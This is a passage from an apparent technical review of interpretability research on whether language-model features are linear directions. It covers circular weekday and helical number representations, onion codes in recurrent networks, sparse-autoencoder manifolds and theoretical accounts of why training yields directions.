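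The relationship is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could train a program to estimate how often an answer occurs in the training data from how well the linear formula works. For relations the program wasn't trained on, about 70% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count.

None of this proves that frequency causes the linear form, because the researchers didn't change the training data. Countries and capitals differ from stars and constellations in many ways besides frequency. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The correlation with co-occurrence was 0.46, lower than the 0.57 for the answer's frequency alone. This study measured agreement with the model's answer instead of successful edits, and counted documents instead of training sequences,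 so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### What the offset contributes

Rohweder and colleagues propose instead that some relations fit because the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector before the text mentions any relation. In OLMo-3-7B, the formula matched the model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% of the time for a person's father. *France* is closely associated with *Paris*, whereas few people are known for who their father is.

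To test this, they used a variant of the Jacobian lens. They ran the model on prompts like "France is known for" and calculated the average slope of the output with respect to the subject's vector. Applied to a new country, this slope gives a ranking of the words the model is inclined to write about it. They then scored how high the answer to a particular question, such as the country's capital, ranked. Across 28 relations, this score had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the linear formula fitted, even though it was calculated without using examples of the relation. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

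The prediction failed for relations with very few or very many possible answers. For example, the formula worked well for the gender of a first name because there were only two possible answers, even though people are not known for the gender of their names.

Some of the scores also reflect flaws in the data. Like the earlier studies, this one counted an answer as correct if its first token matched. For the university a person attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, an answer that requires no knowledge of the person. Some names led the model to the wrong person. For the actor Barry Sobel, it produced words like *Jewish* and *Israel*, which fit a Brazilian rabbi called Henry Sobel.

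If the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector, different relations might share a matrix and differ only in the offset. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with two pairs of relations that apply to the same subjects. They combined the offset from one relation with the other relation's matrix. The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix and constant | Other relation's matrix, own constant | Constant alone |
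|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Country's capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

In all 22 countries, the capital is not the largest city, so the same city could not be correct for both relations. With the largest-city matrix and the capital constant, the formula still gave the capital for 12 countries. The constant therefore seems to determine which relation the formula computes, while the matrix extracts what the model associates with the subject.

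This resembles the result from Llama-2-7b, where one concept lens worked for many relations and only the offset changed. It is also closer to king − man + woman than a separate matrix for every relation would be. But the evidence comes from only two pairs of relations, which were already similar. Even with its own matrix and constant, the formula missed 10 of the 22 capitals, all of which the model got right.

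## Features that no single direction captures

Counting forward through the week also can't be expressed as an offset because, as with opposites, repeating the step leads back to the start. For example, going two days ahead seven times returns to the same day of the week. Some language models can still answer questions about counting days, and their activations for the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle.

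### Seven days at equal angles

Put Monday at (1, 0) and each following day a seventh of a turn further round:

- Monday = (1, 0)
- Tuesday = (0.62, 0.78)
- Wednesday = (−0.22, 0.97)
- Thursday = (−0.90, 0.43)
- Friday = (−0.90, −0.43)
- Saturday = (−0.22, −0.97)
- Sunday = (0.62, −0.78)

Tuesday and Sunday have the same projection, 0.62, onto the direction (1, 0). Some other directions give every day a different projection, but none puts all seven days in order. Around the circle, the projection onto any direction rises for half a turn and falls for the other half. At most four of the seven steps from one day to the next can therefore increase the projection, so at most five consecutive days can be in order. The direction (−0.97, −0.22) puts Monday to Friday in order, with projections of −0.97, −0.78, 0, 0.78 and 0.97, but Sunday (−0.43) falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, and Saturday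 (0.43) falls between Wednesday and Thursday.

A single direction can still detect one day. The projection onto Wednesday's direction is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and lower for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday. But no single offset takes every day to the day after next. The offset from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97), and the offset from Wednesday to Friday is (−0.68, −1.41), which is just as long but points 103 degrees away. A matrix that rotates every vector by 103 degrees takes each day to the day after next, so this relation fits the more general formula with a matrix.

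### How to find a circle without looking for one

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for such shapes with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder reconstructing points on a circle from a few directions at a time tends to learn many directions in the same plane, and neighbouring ones have high cosine similarity. The researchers therefore grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their main axes of variation.

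In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. Circles for days and months also appeared in Mistral 7B. The circle usually lay along the second and third axes. Its radius changed with intensity, which varied along the first axis, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

A flat plot of two unrelated features also has two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition of a feature that is truly two-dimensional. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into simpler parts. It can split in two ways:

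- The parts may be statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example, if knowing one says nothing about the other.
- The feature may be a mixture of parts that are never active together, such as different breeds of dog.

The two coordinates of a point on a circle aren't independent, because knowing the horizontal one narrows the vertical one to two values. Rotating the axes doesn't change this.

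Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers measured how close they came. For the days, one coordinate gave at least 0.95 bits of information about the other under every rotation. The mixture score is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line, and for the days it was 47.5%. If each day were a single point, the score would still be at least two sevenths, because a line can pass through any two points. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 groups by both scores combined, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

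### Changing the day by changing the angle

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

For the two larger models, the researchers trained a probe whose two outputs give a day's position on the circle. They then replaced that position with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In the example, moving Monday to Thursday should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this edit shifted the scores almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire activation. The effect faded around layers 15–17, where the model copies the day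 to the last token.

The researchers also moved activations to points where no day lies, at many angles and distances from the centre. Mistral's answers indicated that the angle determines which day the model uses. The plane that the autoencoder found at layer 8 worked for these edits, though slightly less well than a plane fitted to the task. The autoencoder's plane also worked at layer 6, where the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

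### Whether anything lies between the days

Olah suggested testing whether a feature is continuous by finding the position of midnight on Tuesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral. "Very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represented time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured the size of such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 99.8% of the variation between hours of the day lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, the shifts went in the expected direction but never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the predicted hour, while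 moving it along the early-to-late difference outside the plane shifted it by one or two hours.

Gupta and colleagues then moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's later activations and predictions changed little near each day and quickly between days. These stable regions also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. In about 33,000 web excerpts that ended in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with nothing between them.

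In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the probabilities of the related words changed gradually. Gupta and colleagues also got a smoother change when they steered at layer 28, close to the output. But near the output, moving from one word's scores to another's changes the probabilities gradually whether or not the model represents anything between the two. The evidence from natural text is stronger and favours seven separate directions that lie in the same plane.

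### Numbers on a helix

Days only repeat, while numbers repeat in their last digit and also grow. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They approximated the activation for a number *a* from 0 to 99 as a sum of nine fixed directions. The first is multiplied by *a* itself. The others come in pairs, multiplied by

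cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

for periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a period of 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a point on the circle because they have the same last digit. A line combined with one such circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. With a period of 2, the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, and the sine is always 0, so evenness has an ordinary direction.

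To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation there with the fitted helix for the right number, *a*. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for its nine main axes of variation. A fit that used powers of *a* instead of circles raised it by 3.09. The helix did worse than the main axes on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the activations must contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

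The circles make it possible to add numbers by adding angles. On the circle with a period of 10, the numbers 7 and 8 lie at 252 and 288 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, the same as 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Adding the vectors doesn't achieve this:

(−0.31, −0.95) + (0.31, −0.95) = (0, −1.90)

The sum of the two vectors points to 270 degrees, halfway between 7 and 8, whereas the correct answer, 5, lies at 180 degrees, or (−1, 0). Getting the correct answer requires multiplying coordinates, since cos(α + β) = cos α × cos β − sin α × sin β. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in GPT-J copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9–14. The MLP blocks of layers 14–18 then build the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into scores for the answer.

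The helix therefore isn't one-dimensional, although one direction does put the numbers in order. Distance along that direction doesn't measure the intensity of a feature, because 80 lies twice as far along it as 40 but isn't a more intense version of 40.

### Presence and value

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is there, such as the word *cat*, while a value-coding feature gives a number, such as a coordinate. If (1, 0) is the direction for French, (2, 0) means that the text is more clearly French, but if (1, 0) means 100 kilometres east of Denver, (2, 0) means a different place. A dot product can read both kinds, so a successful probe doesn't show which kind a feature is.

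The researchers produced value-coding features by training a small network to tell in which direction one American city lies from another. Linear probes could read each city's two coordinates from the vectors the network learned for 1,000 cities. Probes trained on some of the cities also placed the others correctly on the map. Keeping only the directions for the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22.4%. Two ordinary value-coding directions therefore account for the map, despite its elaborate appearance.

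A circle of months can also arise from how often words occur together. One experiment trained an autoencoder to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the learned directions for the twelve months formed a circle. Each direction represents the presence of one word, so a point between January and February has no meaning. With more dimensions in the autoencoder, the directions moved closer to right angles with one another and the circle disappeared.

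A circle in a plot is therefore weak evidence that a model represents an angle. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape matches how often the items occur together. In the city data, each pair of cities occurred only once, so co-occurrence can't explain the map. The weekday clusters look more like presence coding, although the edits by Engels and colleagues show that a model can use the arrangement for arithmetic.

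### Position stored as size

In all of these cases, different values point in different directions or lie at different points along a line that a probe can read. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a representation without this property. They trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. A recurrent network has to keep the whole sequence in one vector, which it updates after each token.

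Suppose that token A is (1, 0) and token B is (0, 1), and that the network multiplies the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The larger number in (1.01, 0.1) is in A's position, so the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second token is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) then leaves (0.01, 0), so the third is A. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. It removes each layer by taking the token it has just output as its next input.

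To find out which code a network uses, the researchers replaced tokens in the stored vector and checked whether the network repeated the changed sequence. They tried three kinds of edit, each based on a different assumption: that each position has its own set of directions, that each pair of neighbouring tokens does, or that size encodes position. The table gives the success rates for four of the six network sizes.

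| Numbers in the stored vector | Directions for each position | Directions for each pair | Position as size |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

With 30 possible tokens in nine positions, representing every combination separately would take 270 directions, while the onion needs only 30. That may be why only the smallest networks depend on it. The last column shows that the size-based edit also works on the largest networks, even though they have separate directions for each position, so a successful edit isn't enough to determine which code a network uses.

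Onion representations are still additive, since the stored vector is a sum. But they don't meet the scaling condition, because multiplying A's vector by 0.1 moves A to a later position instead of making it weaker. Neither a linear probe nor an ordinary non-linear one could recover the sequence from the 64-number networks. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers but didn't test this. The onion code suits memorizing a list in order but may be of little use for anything else.

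### Whether a curved feature can still be linear

The weekday circle is linear by Olah's two criteria, adding and scaling. The cone and the spokes fit scaling, in which a longer vector at the same angle still means the same day. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the preceding text shifted all seven days together without rotating them, which is what would happen if the model added a vector for the context. Engels and colleagues accept this reading in a footnote, and call their circles non-linear only in the sense that they need more than one dimension.

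Olah's reply treats every point of a curve as its own direction. He admits, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, that none of these directions is privileged and that counting them as features would give infinitely many potential features. Treating points this way makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The earlier code for French, in which a little French and a lot of French point in different directions, breaks the scaling condition. But a defender could call these two separate features, which would remove the violation. The same defense works for any set of points as long as no two lie in the same direction from zero.

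This defence fails for onion representations, where the same token in two positions points in the same direction. The criteria therefore exclude some representations, but very few unless researchers specify the features in advance. For weekdays, they could predict that lengthening Wednesday's vector leaves the answer unchanged. The edits at different distances from the centre test this kind of prediction.

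Features can also combine in ways other than addition. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when language models represent the mean and spread of the values they predict, the activations form a curved sheet that can't be rebuilt by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread. This would happen, for example, if part of the activation depended on the mean multiplied by the spread. The result counts against the idea that features add only if mean and spread are two features, rather than one feature with two dimensions.

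### Curves that autoencoders cut into pieces

Researchers often call a curved set of activations a feature manifold. Bhalla and colleagues found such curves and surfaces in Llama-3.1-8B for ages, temperatures and colours, and they generalize the additive formula to allow for them:

activation = point on curve 1 + point on curve 2 + …

Only a few of the curves or surfaces contribute to any one activation. If each is a straight ray from zero, the formula becomes the usual sum of directions. The formula is a working model, and real networks may not follow it.

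A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve with a few directions that together span the space containing it, or with many directions that each cover a short stretch. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes the second pattern for a model's count of the characters in a line. Ten learned directions cover the curve, with two or three active at a time, and combinations of them closely reproduce 150 points on it. Someone who examined the ten features separately would see ten detectors for different ranges and could miss that they together represent one count.

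Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders usually learn an untidy mixture of both patterns. They suggest this is why repeated training runs produce different features, since there are many ways to divide the same curve. It could also explain some failures of steering, because adding one local direction moves the activation off the curve.

In the seven-day example, the straight path from Monday to Thursday leaves the circle. Its midpoint, (0.05, 0.22), is close to the centre, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight and curved distances in a model given random walks over a grid of arbitrary words. Distances along the fitted surface reproduced the grid and matched the model's behaviour, while straight-line distances distorted the grid. But staying on a fitted curve doesn't guarantee meaningful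 activations either, because the stretches between weekdays are empty.

### Directions that move

A feature's direction can differ between contexts, even if it has a single direction in each. In two models, *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) measured how context moves words from their positions in a neutral context. In plots along the three main axes, words moved by different amounts and in different directions, with no single direction dominating, so the context did not add the same vector to every word. The uniform shift that Gupta and colleagues saw for weekdays may therefore not extend to the whole vocabulary.

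Further training can also change a feature's direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen3 model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In the original model, one direction separated 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions with 99.75% accuracy. Linear probes still separated the two groups perfectly after this training, but the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only about 0.45.

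The study covers one model, and a classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached 96%, so the direction may have more to do with vocabulary than with reasoning. The old and new directions have a cosine of 0.45. Two random directions in this model's 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the new direction is still much closer to the old one than chance would predict. Nabi points out that one training method extracts such a direction once and keeps it fixed throughout. That fixed direction would end up about 63 degrees away from the new one.

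## Why training produces directions

Training doesn't have to produce directions. In one experiment, for example, the smallest recurrent networks learned "onion representations", which encode a token's position by magnitude rather than direction. Directions are still very common, and explanations for this are based on how layers read their input, the task of predicting the next token, or which features occur together in text.

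### Reading a feature in one step

Attention and MLP blocks in a transformer both begin by taking dot products with the residual stream. If French has its own direction, a neuron in the next MLP block can respond to French in a single step, because its input vector can act as a probe for that direction. Elhage and colleagues call such features linearly accessible.

The Othello model shows what the alternative costs. With *m* for whose stone it is and *t* for whose turn it is, black stones are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so no single dot product can detect them. Two ReLU neurons can:

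ReLU(m + t − 1) + ReLU(−m − t − 1)

The sum is 1 for black stones and 0 for white ones. But this calculation takes up part of an MLP block, and only later blocks can use the result. If colour had its own direction, the first block could use it.

Neurons also naturally produce directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron set up to match a pattern responds more strongly the better the match. A stronger response lengthens the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream without changing its direction, as Olah's scaling condition requires.

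Representing inputs as sums of feature directions can also let a network apply what it learns in one context to others. Suppose that a neuron's weights start at 0 and that training teaches it to respond to red squares but not to blue ones. Each training step adds a multiple of an input vector to the weights, so they end up pointing along red square − blue square. If the model represents a red square as red + square and a blue square as blue + square, this difference is red − blue, and the neuron also responds to red circles, even though it was never trained on them. If each coloured shape instead has its own direction at right angles to the others, the neuron's response to a red circle is 0.

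All of this makes directions an efficient way to represent features, but a network doesn't have to use them. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a network with several layers can store features non-linearly and retrieve them, and they offer only an intuition that this is generally inefficient. When dimensions are scarce, another code can work better, as may have happened in the recurrent networks. A feature that is easy to read also doesn't necessarily meet the scaling condition.

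The number of neurons also limits the argument. Garg and colleagues note that a layer has only as many probes as neurons, although its input may contain far more readable features. With 49,152 neurons in each MLP layer, GPT-3 could not give each of a million features its own neuron. Garg and colleagues conclude that each layer must do more than extract individual features. Most neurons may respond to mixtures of features, which are also easier to compute when the features are directions.

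### A model of concepts and next tokens

The reading argument leaves out what the model is trained to do, but Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) start from the training task in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their simplified language, every token is a combination of *m* yes-or-no concepts, such as whether it is royal and whether it is female. With three concepts, there are eight tokens. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token can be *king* or *queen*.

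The model has no layers. It learns one vector f(d) for each kind of context *d* and one vector g(c) for each token *c*, and applies softmax to their dot products to get probabilities. f(d) corresponds to a transformer's final vector, and g(c) to a column of its unembedding matrix. Training minimizes cross-entropy, which is the average of −log P(correct token). Each token's vector can be anywhere, so the set-up doesn't require the offset from *king* to *queen* to be parallel to the offset from *man* to *woman*.

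Suppose that 40% of people in this language are women, whatever their other properties. As in Park and colleagues' derivation, the dot product of a context vector with queen − king is the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities. For every context *d* that leaves gender open, the offsets for both pairs then give the same result:

f(d) · [g(queen) − g(king)] = f(d) · [g(woman) − g(man)] = log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41

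Any difference between the two offsets must therefore be at right angles to all of these context vectors. Jiang and colleagues state in their theorem that the offsets are parallel once the perpendicular part of each is removed, but their proof shows that they are then equal.

The theorem assumes more than correct predictions. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", *man* and *woman* both have a probability of 0 in this language, so the data don't determine their ratio, but the theorem assumes that the learned ratio is still 0.4 to 0.6. It also assumes that the concepts are independent, or at least have matching ratios. If gender depends directly on three other concepts, a more general version of the theorem shows only that the gender offsets lie in a space of at most 2³ = 8 dimensions.

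### What gradient descent adds

Jiang and colleagues give a second argument, which uses contexts that settle a concept and doesn't depend on matching ratios. If a context fixes the gender as female, *king* should have a probability of 0. Softmax never gives exactly 0, so training keeps pushing the scores of *king* and *queen* further apart.

Let *w₁* be the vector for a context that fixes the gender as female, *w₀* the vector for one that fixes it as male, and *v* the offset queen − king. Jiang and colleagues study this part of the loss:

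e^(−v · w₁) + e^(v · w₀)

Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes *v* in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, adds multiples of *w₁* to *v* and subtracts multiples of *w₀* from it. It does the same to the offset woman − man, so the part that the two offsets share keeps growing and their original difference matters less and less.

For example, let *w₁* be (1, 0) and *w₀* be (−1, 0), and let the two offsets start at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), which point in opposite directions. Training changes only their first numbers. When these reach 1, the cosine between the offsets is 0.6, and when they reach 5, it is 0.98. In symbols, the theorem says that

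cos(v, v′) → 1

for any two offsets *v* and *v′* that belong to the same concept. The approach is slow. With very small steps, getting from 0 to 10 in the example takes about 150 times as long as getting from 0 to 5.

Real contexts rarely make a word impossible, but the argument changes little if the word is only very unlikely. If *queen* is 1,000 times as probable as *king* in female contexts, and the reverse is true in male ones, the first number stops growing at log 1,000, or about 6.9, and the cosine is 0.99.

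When training changes the context vectors as well as the token vectors, the context offsets line up with the token offsets. Each training step on the loss e^(−u · v) adds a multiple of *v* to *u* and a multiple of *u* to *v*. If *u* is (1, 0) and *v* is (0, 1), adding half of each to the other gives (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. In the final layer, the token offset is used to read a concept and the context offset is used to change it. Their alignment could explain why the ordinary dot product works fairly well for real models, even though Park and colleagues showed that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. The proof assumes that all the vectors start at right angles, with equal lengths within each group, which is approximately true of random vectors with many dimensions.

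The main weakness of these theorems is that they cover only one part of the training problem. A real model must also learn many other concepts at once, and these can interfere with one another. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples with three concepts, training on too few kinds of context left the offsets for one concept parallel only among tokens that matched on a second concept. If the two concepts were gender and royalty, the offset from *king* to *queen* would differ from the offset from *man* to *woman*.

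### Tests of the theory

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether full training gives the same result. They generated random networks of dependent concepts, hid some of the concepts in each example, and trained the model to predict the complete combination. The table shows the average cosines between offsets for the same concept.

| Training data | Between token offsets | Between context offsets | Between token and context offsets |
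|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 concepts, all tokens and contexts | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 7 concepts, all tokens and contexts | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 choices of which to hide | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some tokens and contexts missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some tokens and contexts missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The concepts in these networks depended on one another, so matching ratios can't explain the high cosines. This supports the argument from gradient descent. Training with Adam gave similar results, and using fewer dimensions reduced the alignment only slightly. But the context offsets are much less aligned in the last two rows, which are the closest to real language, where many combinations of concepts have no word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these models may not have trained for long enough, or that the missing combinations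 create new zero probabilities that change the vectors' directions.

They also tested LLaMA-2-7B on passages from books in two languages. For each language pair, they averaged the differences between the final vectors of matching passages and compared the result with the 27 directions that Park and colleagues had computed from word pairs. The French–Spanish difference was closer to related word-pair directions than to unrelated ones, as the theory predicts, though the cosines were lower than in the simulations. This result supports the predicted match between the directions for reading a concept and for changing it, at least for languages. It doesn't show that gradient descent caused the match, because they didn't change how LLaMA-2 was trained.

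### Features that occur together

Neither argument explains why some feature directions are close together. In the toy model of superposition, features mostly occur independently, so overlap between their directions only causes interference. Prieto and colleagues replaced the made-up features with real words, many of which tend to occur together.

The experiment behind the circle of months used passages of 20 lines or paragraphs from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each of the about 1.6 million training examples was a list of which of 10,000 frequent words occurred in one passage. The autoencoder had the same design as the toy model, with one direction for each word.

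Suppose that *Beatles* and *Lennon* always occur together. Each could have its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the other, or both could use the vector (0.71, 0), which has a squared length of 0.5. With the shared vector, the reading for *Beatles* in a passage with both words is 0.5 from *Beatles* plus 0.5 from *Lennon*, which gives the correct value of 1. If the words were unrelated, the contribution from *Lennon* would be an error. Sharing the vector also halves the total squared length, from 2 to 1, and uses one dimension instead of two.

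Many training methods include weight decay, which pushes weights towards 0 and so favours solutions with a small total squared length. Prieto and colleagues calculate that near-orthogonal packing needs a total squared length roughly equal to the number of features, while fully shared directions need a total equal only to the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals would be roughly 10,000 and 1,000. This reduction is possible only to the extent that a few patterns of co-occurrence account for most of the variation in the text.

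In the experiments, words for related things formed clear clusters when the autoencoder had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. The autoencoder also used the overlap between related words. It could barely recover *Beatles* and the band members' surnames when each was the only word in the input, but it accounted for more than half of their variance in real passages. Context improved the reading for *Beatles* in 81% of the passages that contained it. When a passage mentions related words but not *Beatles*, the negative constant and ReLU suppress the false reading for that word.

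The same autoencoder can therefore use both kinds of packing. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, by the researchers' threshold, while another 4,073 words needed ReLU. The arrangement also depends on the number of dimensions. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, the directions formed a circle in fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs in six to ten, and right angles in 12.

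This could help explain the overlaps that Kozlowski and Boutyline found in Llama models between scales such as *beautiful* to *ugly*. But it can't explain why features become directions, because the autoencoder represents every passage as a sum of word directions by design. The autoencoder is also trained to recover the words in a passage, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next one. Merullo and colleagues provide more direct evidence that co-occurrence affects linear structure in language models, although they show only a correlation.

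### From the last layer to the middle

Jiang and colleagues' theorems apply only to the last layer, because only the final vector goes directly into a dot product with the unembedding. As Lee and colleagues point out, Park and colleagues' proofs have the same limitation, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in middle layers. Probing and steering for sentiment and toxic language work best there and get worse towards the end. Steering for political views also works best in middle layers, and probes for times and places stop improving about halfway through the model.

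Good next-token predictions alone don't determine how a middle layer represents information. If a layer distorted its activations in any reversible way, even a nonlinear one, and the following layers reversed the distortion, the model's predictions would be identical, and so would any training loss that depends only on them. The argument about how layers read activations still applies, because layers built from dot products would need extra steps to reverse the distortion.

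Jiang and colleagues' argument may also apply to some features in earlier layers, because whatever later blocks leave in the residual stream reaches the unembedding. But the logit lens often fails in middle layers, so many of the directions researchers find there can't yet be in the form the unembedding uses.

Lee and colleagues discuss several proposed explanations and consider the problem open. They report that Skean and colleagues (2025) used measures of information, geometry and stability to explain why middle layers often provide better representations, but this doesn't explain why those representations are linear. Henighan and Olah (2023) proposed that networks favor information they can retrieve easily, which Lee and colleagues describe as largely speculative. This proposal resembles the reading argument, and it would apply wherever later layers still need a feature. Frequent co-occurrence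 is another possible explanation, but other factors may matter too.

Part of the gap may come from comparing different features. Jiang and colleagues' concepts distinguish one possible next token from another, while truthfulness and sentiment are properties of a whole passage. Training does little to preserve such properties in the last layer unless they affect the next token. Hernandez and colleagues' test with athletes fits this explanation, since their formula still worked in the later layers when they shortened the prompt. However, the test covered only one relation in one model, and it concerned a fact rather than a property of a passage.

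Lee and colleagues add that researchers most often found non-linear representations in the last layers. One of their three examples, the helix for numbers, doesn't fit well because GPT-J builds the helix for a sum in its middle layers.

### What carries over from word embeddings

The argument from matching ratios is almost the same as the co-occurrence account of word2vec. Both start from dot products that match logarithms of probabilities, and in both, subtracting one word from another cancels what they have in common.

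| Step | Word2vec | Final layer of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the dot product matches | PMI of a word and a neighbour, minus log *k* | Log probability of the next token, plus a constant for each context |
| What remains after subtracting two words | Log ratio of how often the neighbour occurs near each | Log ratio of their probabilities in that context |
| What makes two offsets equal | The same ratios for every neighbour | The same ratios in every context |
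| Where this holds | In the space spanned by the neighbours' vectors | In the space spanned by the final vectors |

The ratios are harder to check in a language model than in word2vec. A word2vec context is a single neighbouring word, so researchers can count how often it occurs near *king* and *queen*. A language model's context is a whole text that may occur only once, so the only way to estimate the ratio may be to use a model. The condition also fails in similar ways. For example, *queen* is far more likely than *king* after "the drag", but *woman* is not similarly more likely than *man*.

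Gradient descent could also help align word2vec's offsets. When two words never occur together, word2vec's loss pushes their dot product down without limit, much as a language model's loss does for an impossible next token. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether gradient descent has this effect on word2vec.

None of these steps applies directly to a middle layer, which has no fixed list of output vectors for its dot products to match. Compression of co-occurrence may be an easier explanation to carry over. Word2vec compresses a table of PMI values, and Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder compresses lists of words, so in both, words with similar patterns of use can share directions. To test this explanation for middle-layer features like truthfulness, researchers would first need to know which texts have each feature to count how often the features occur together.
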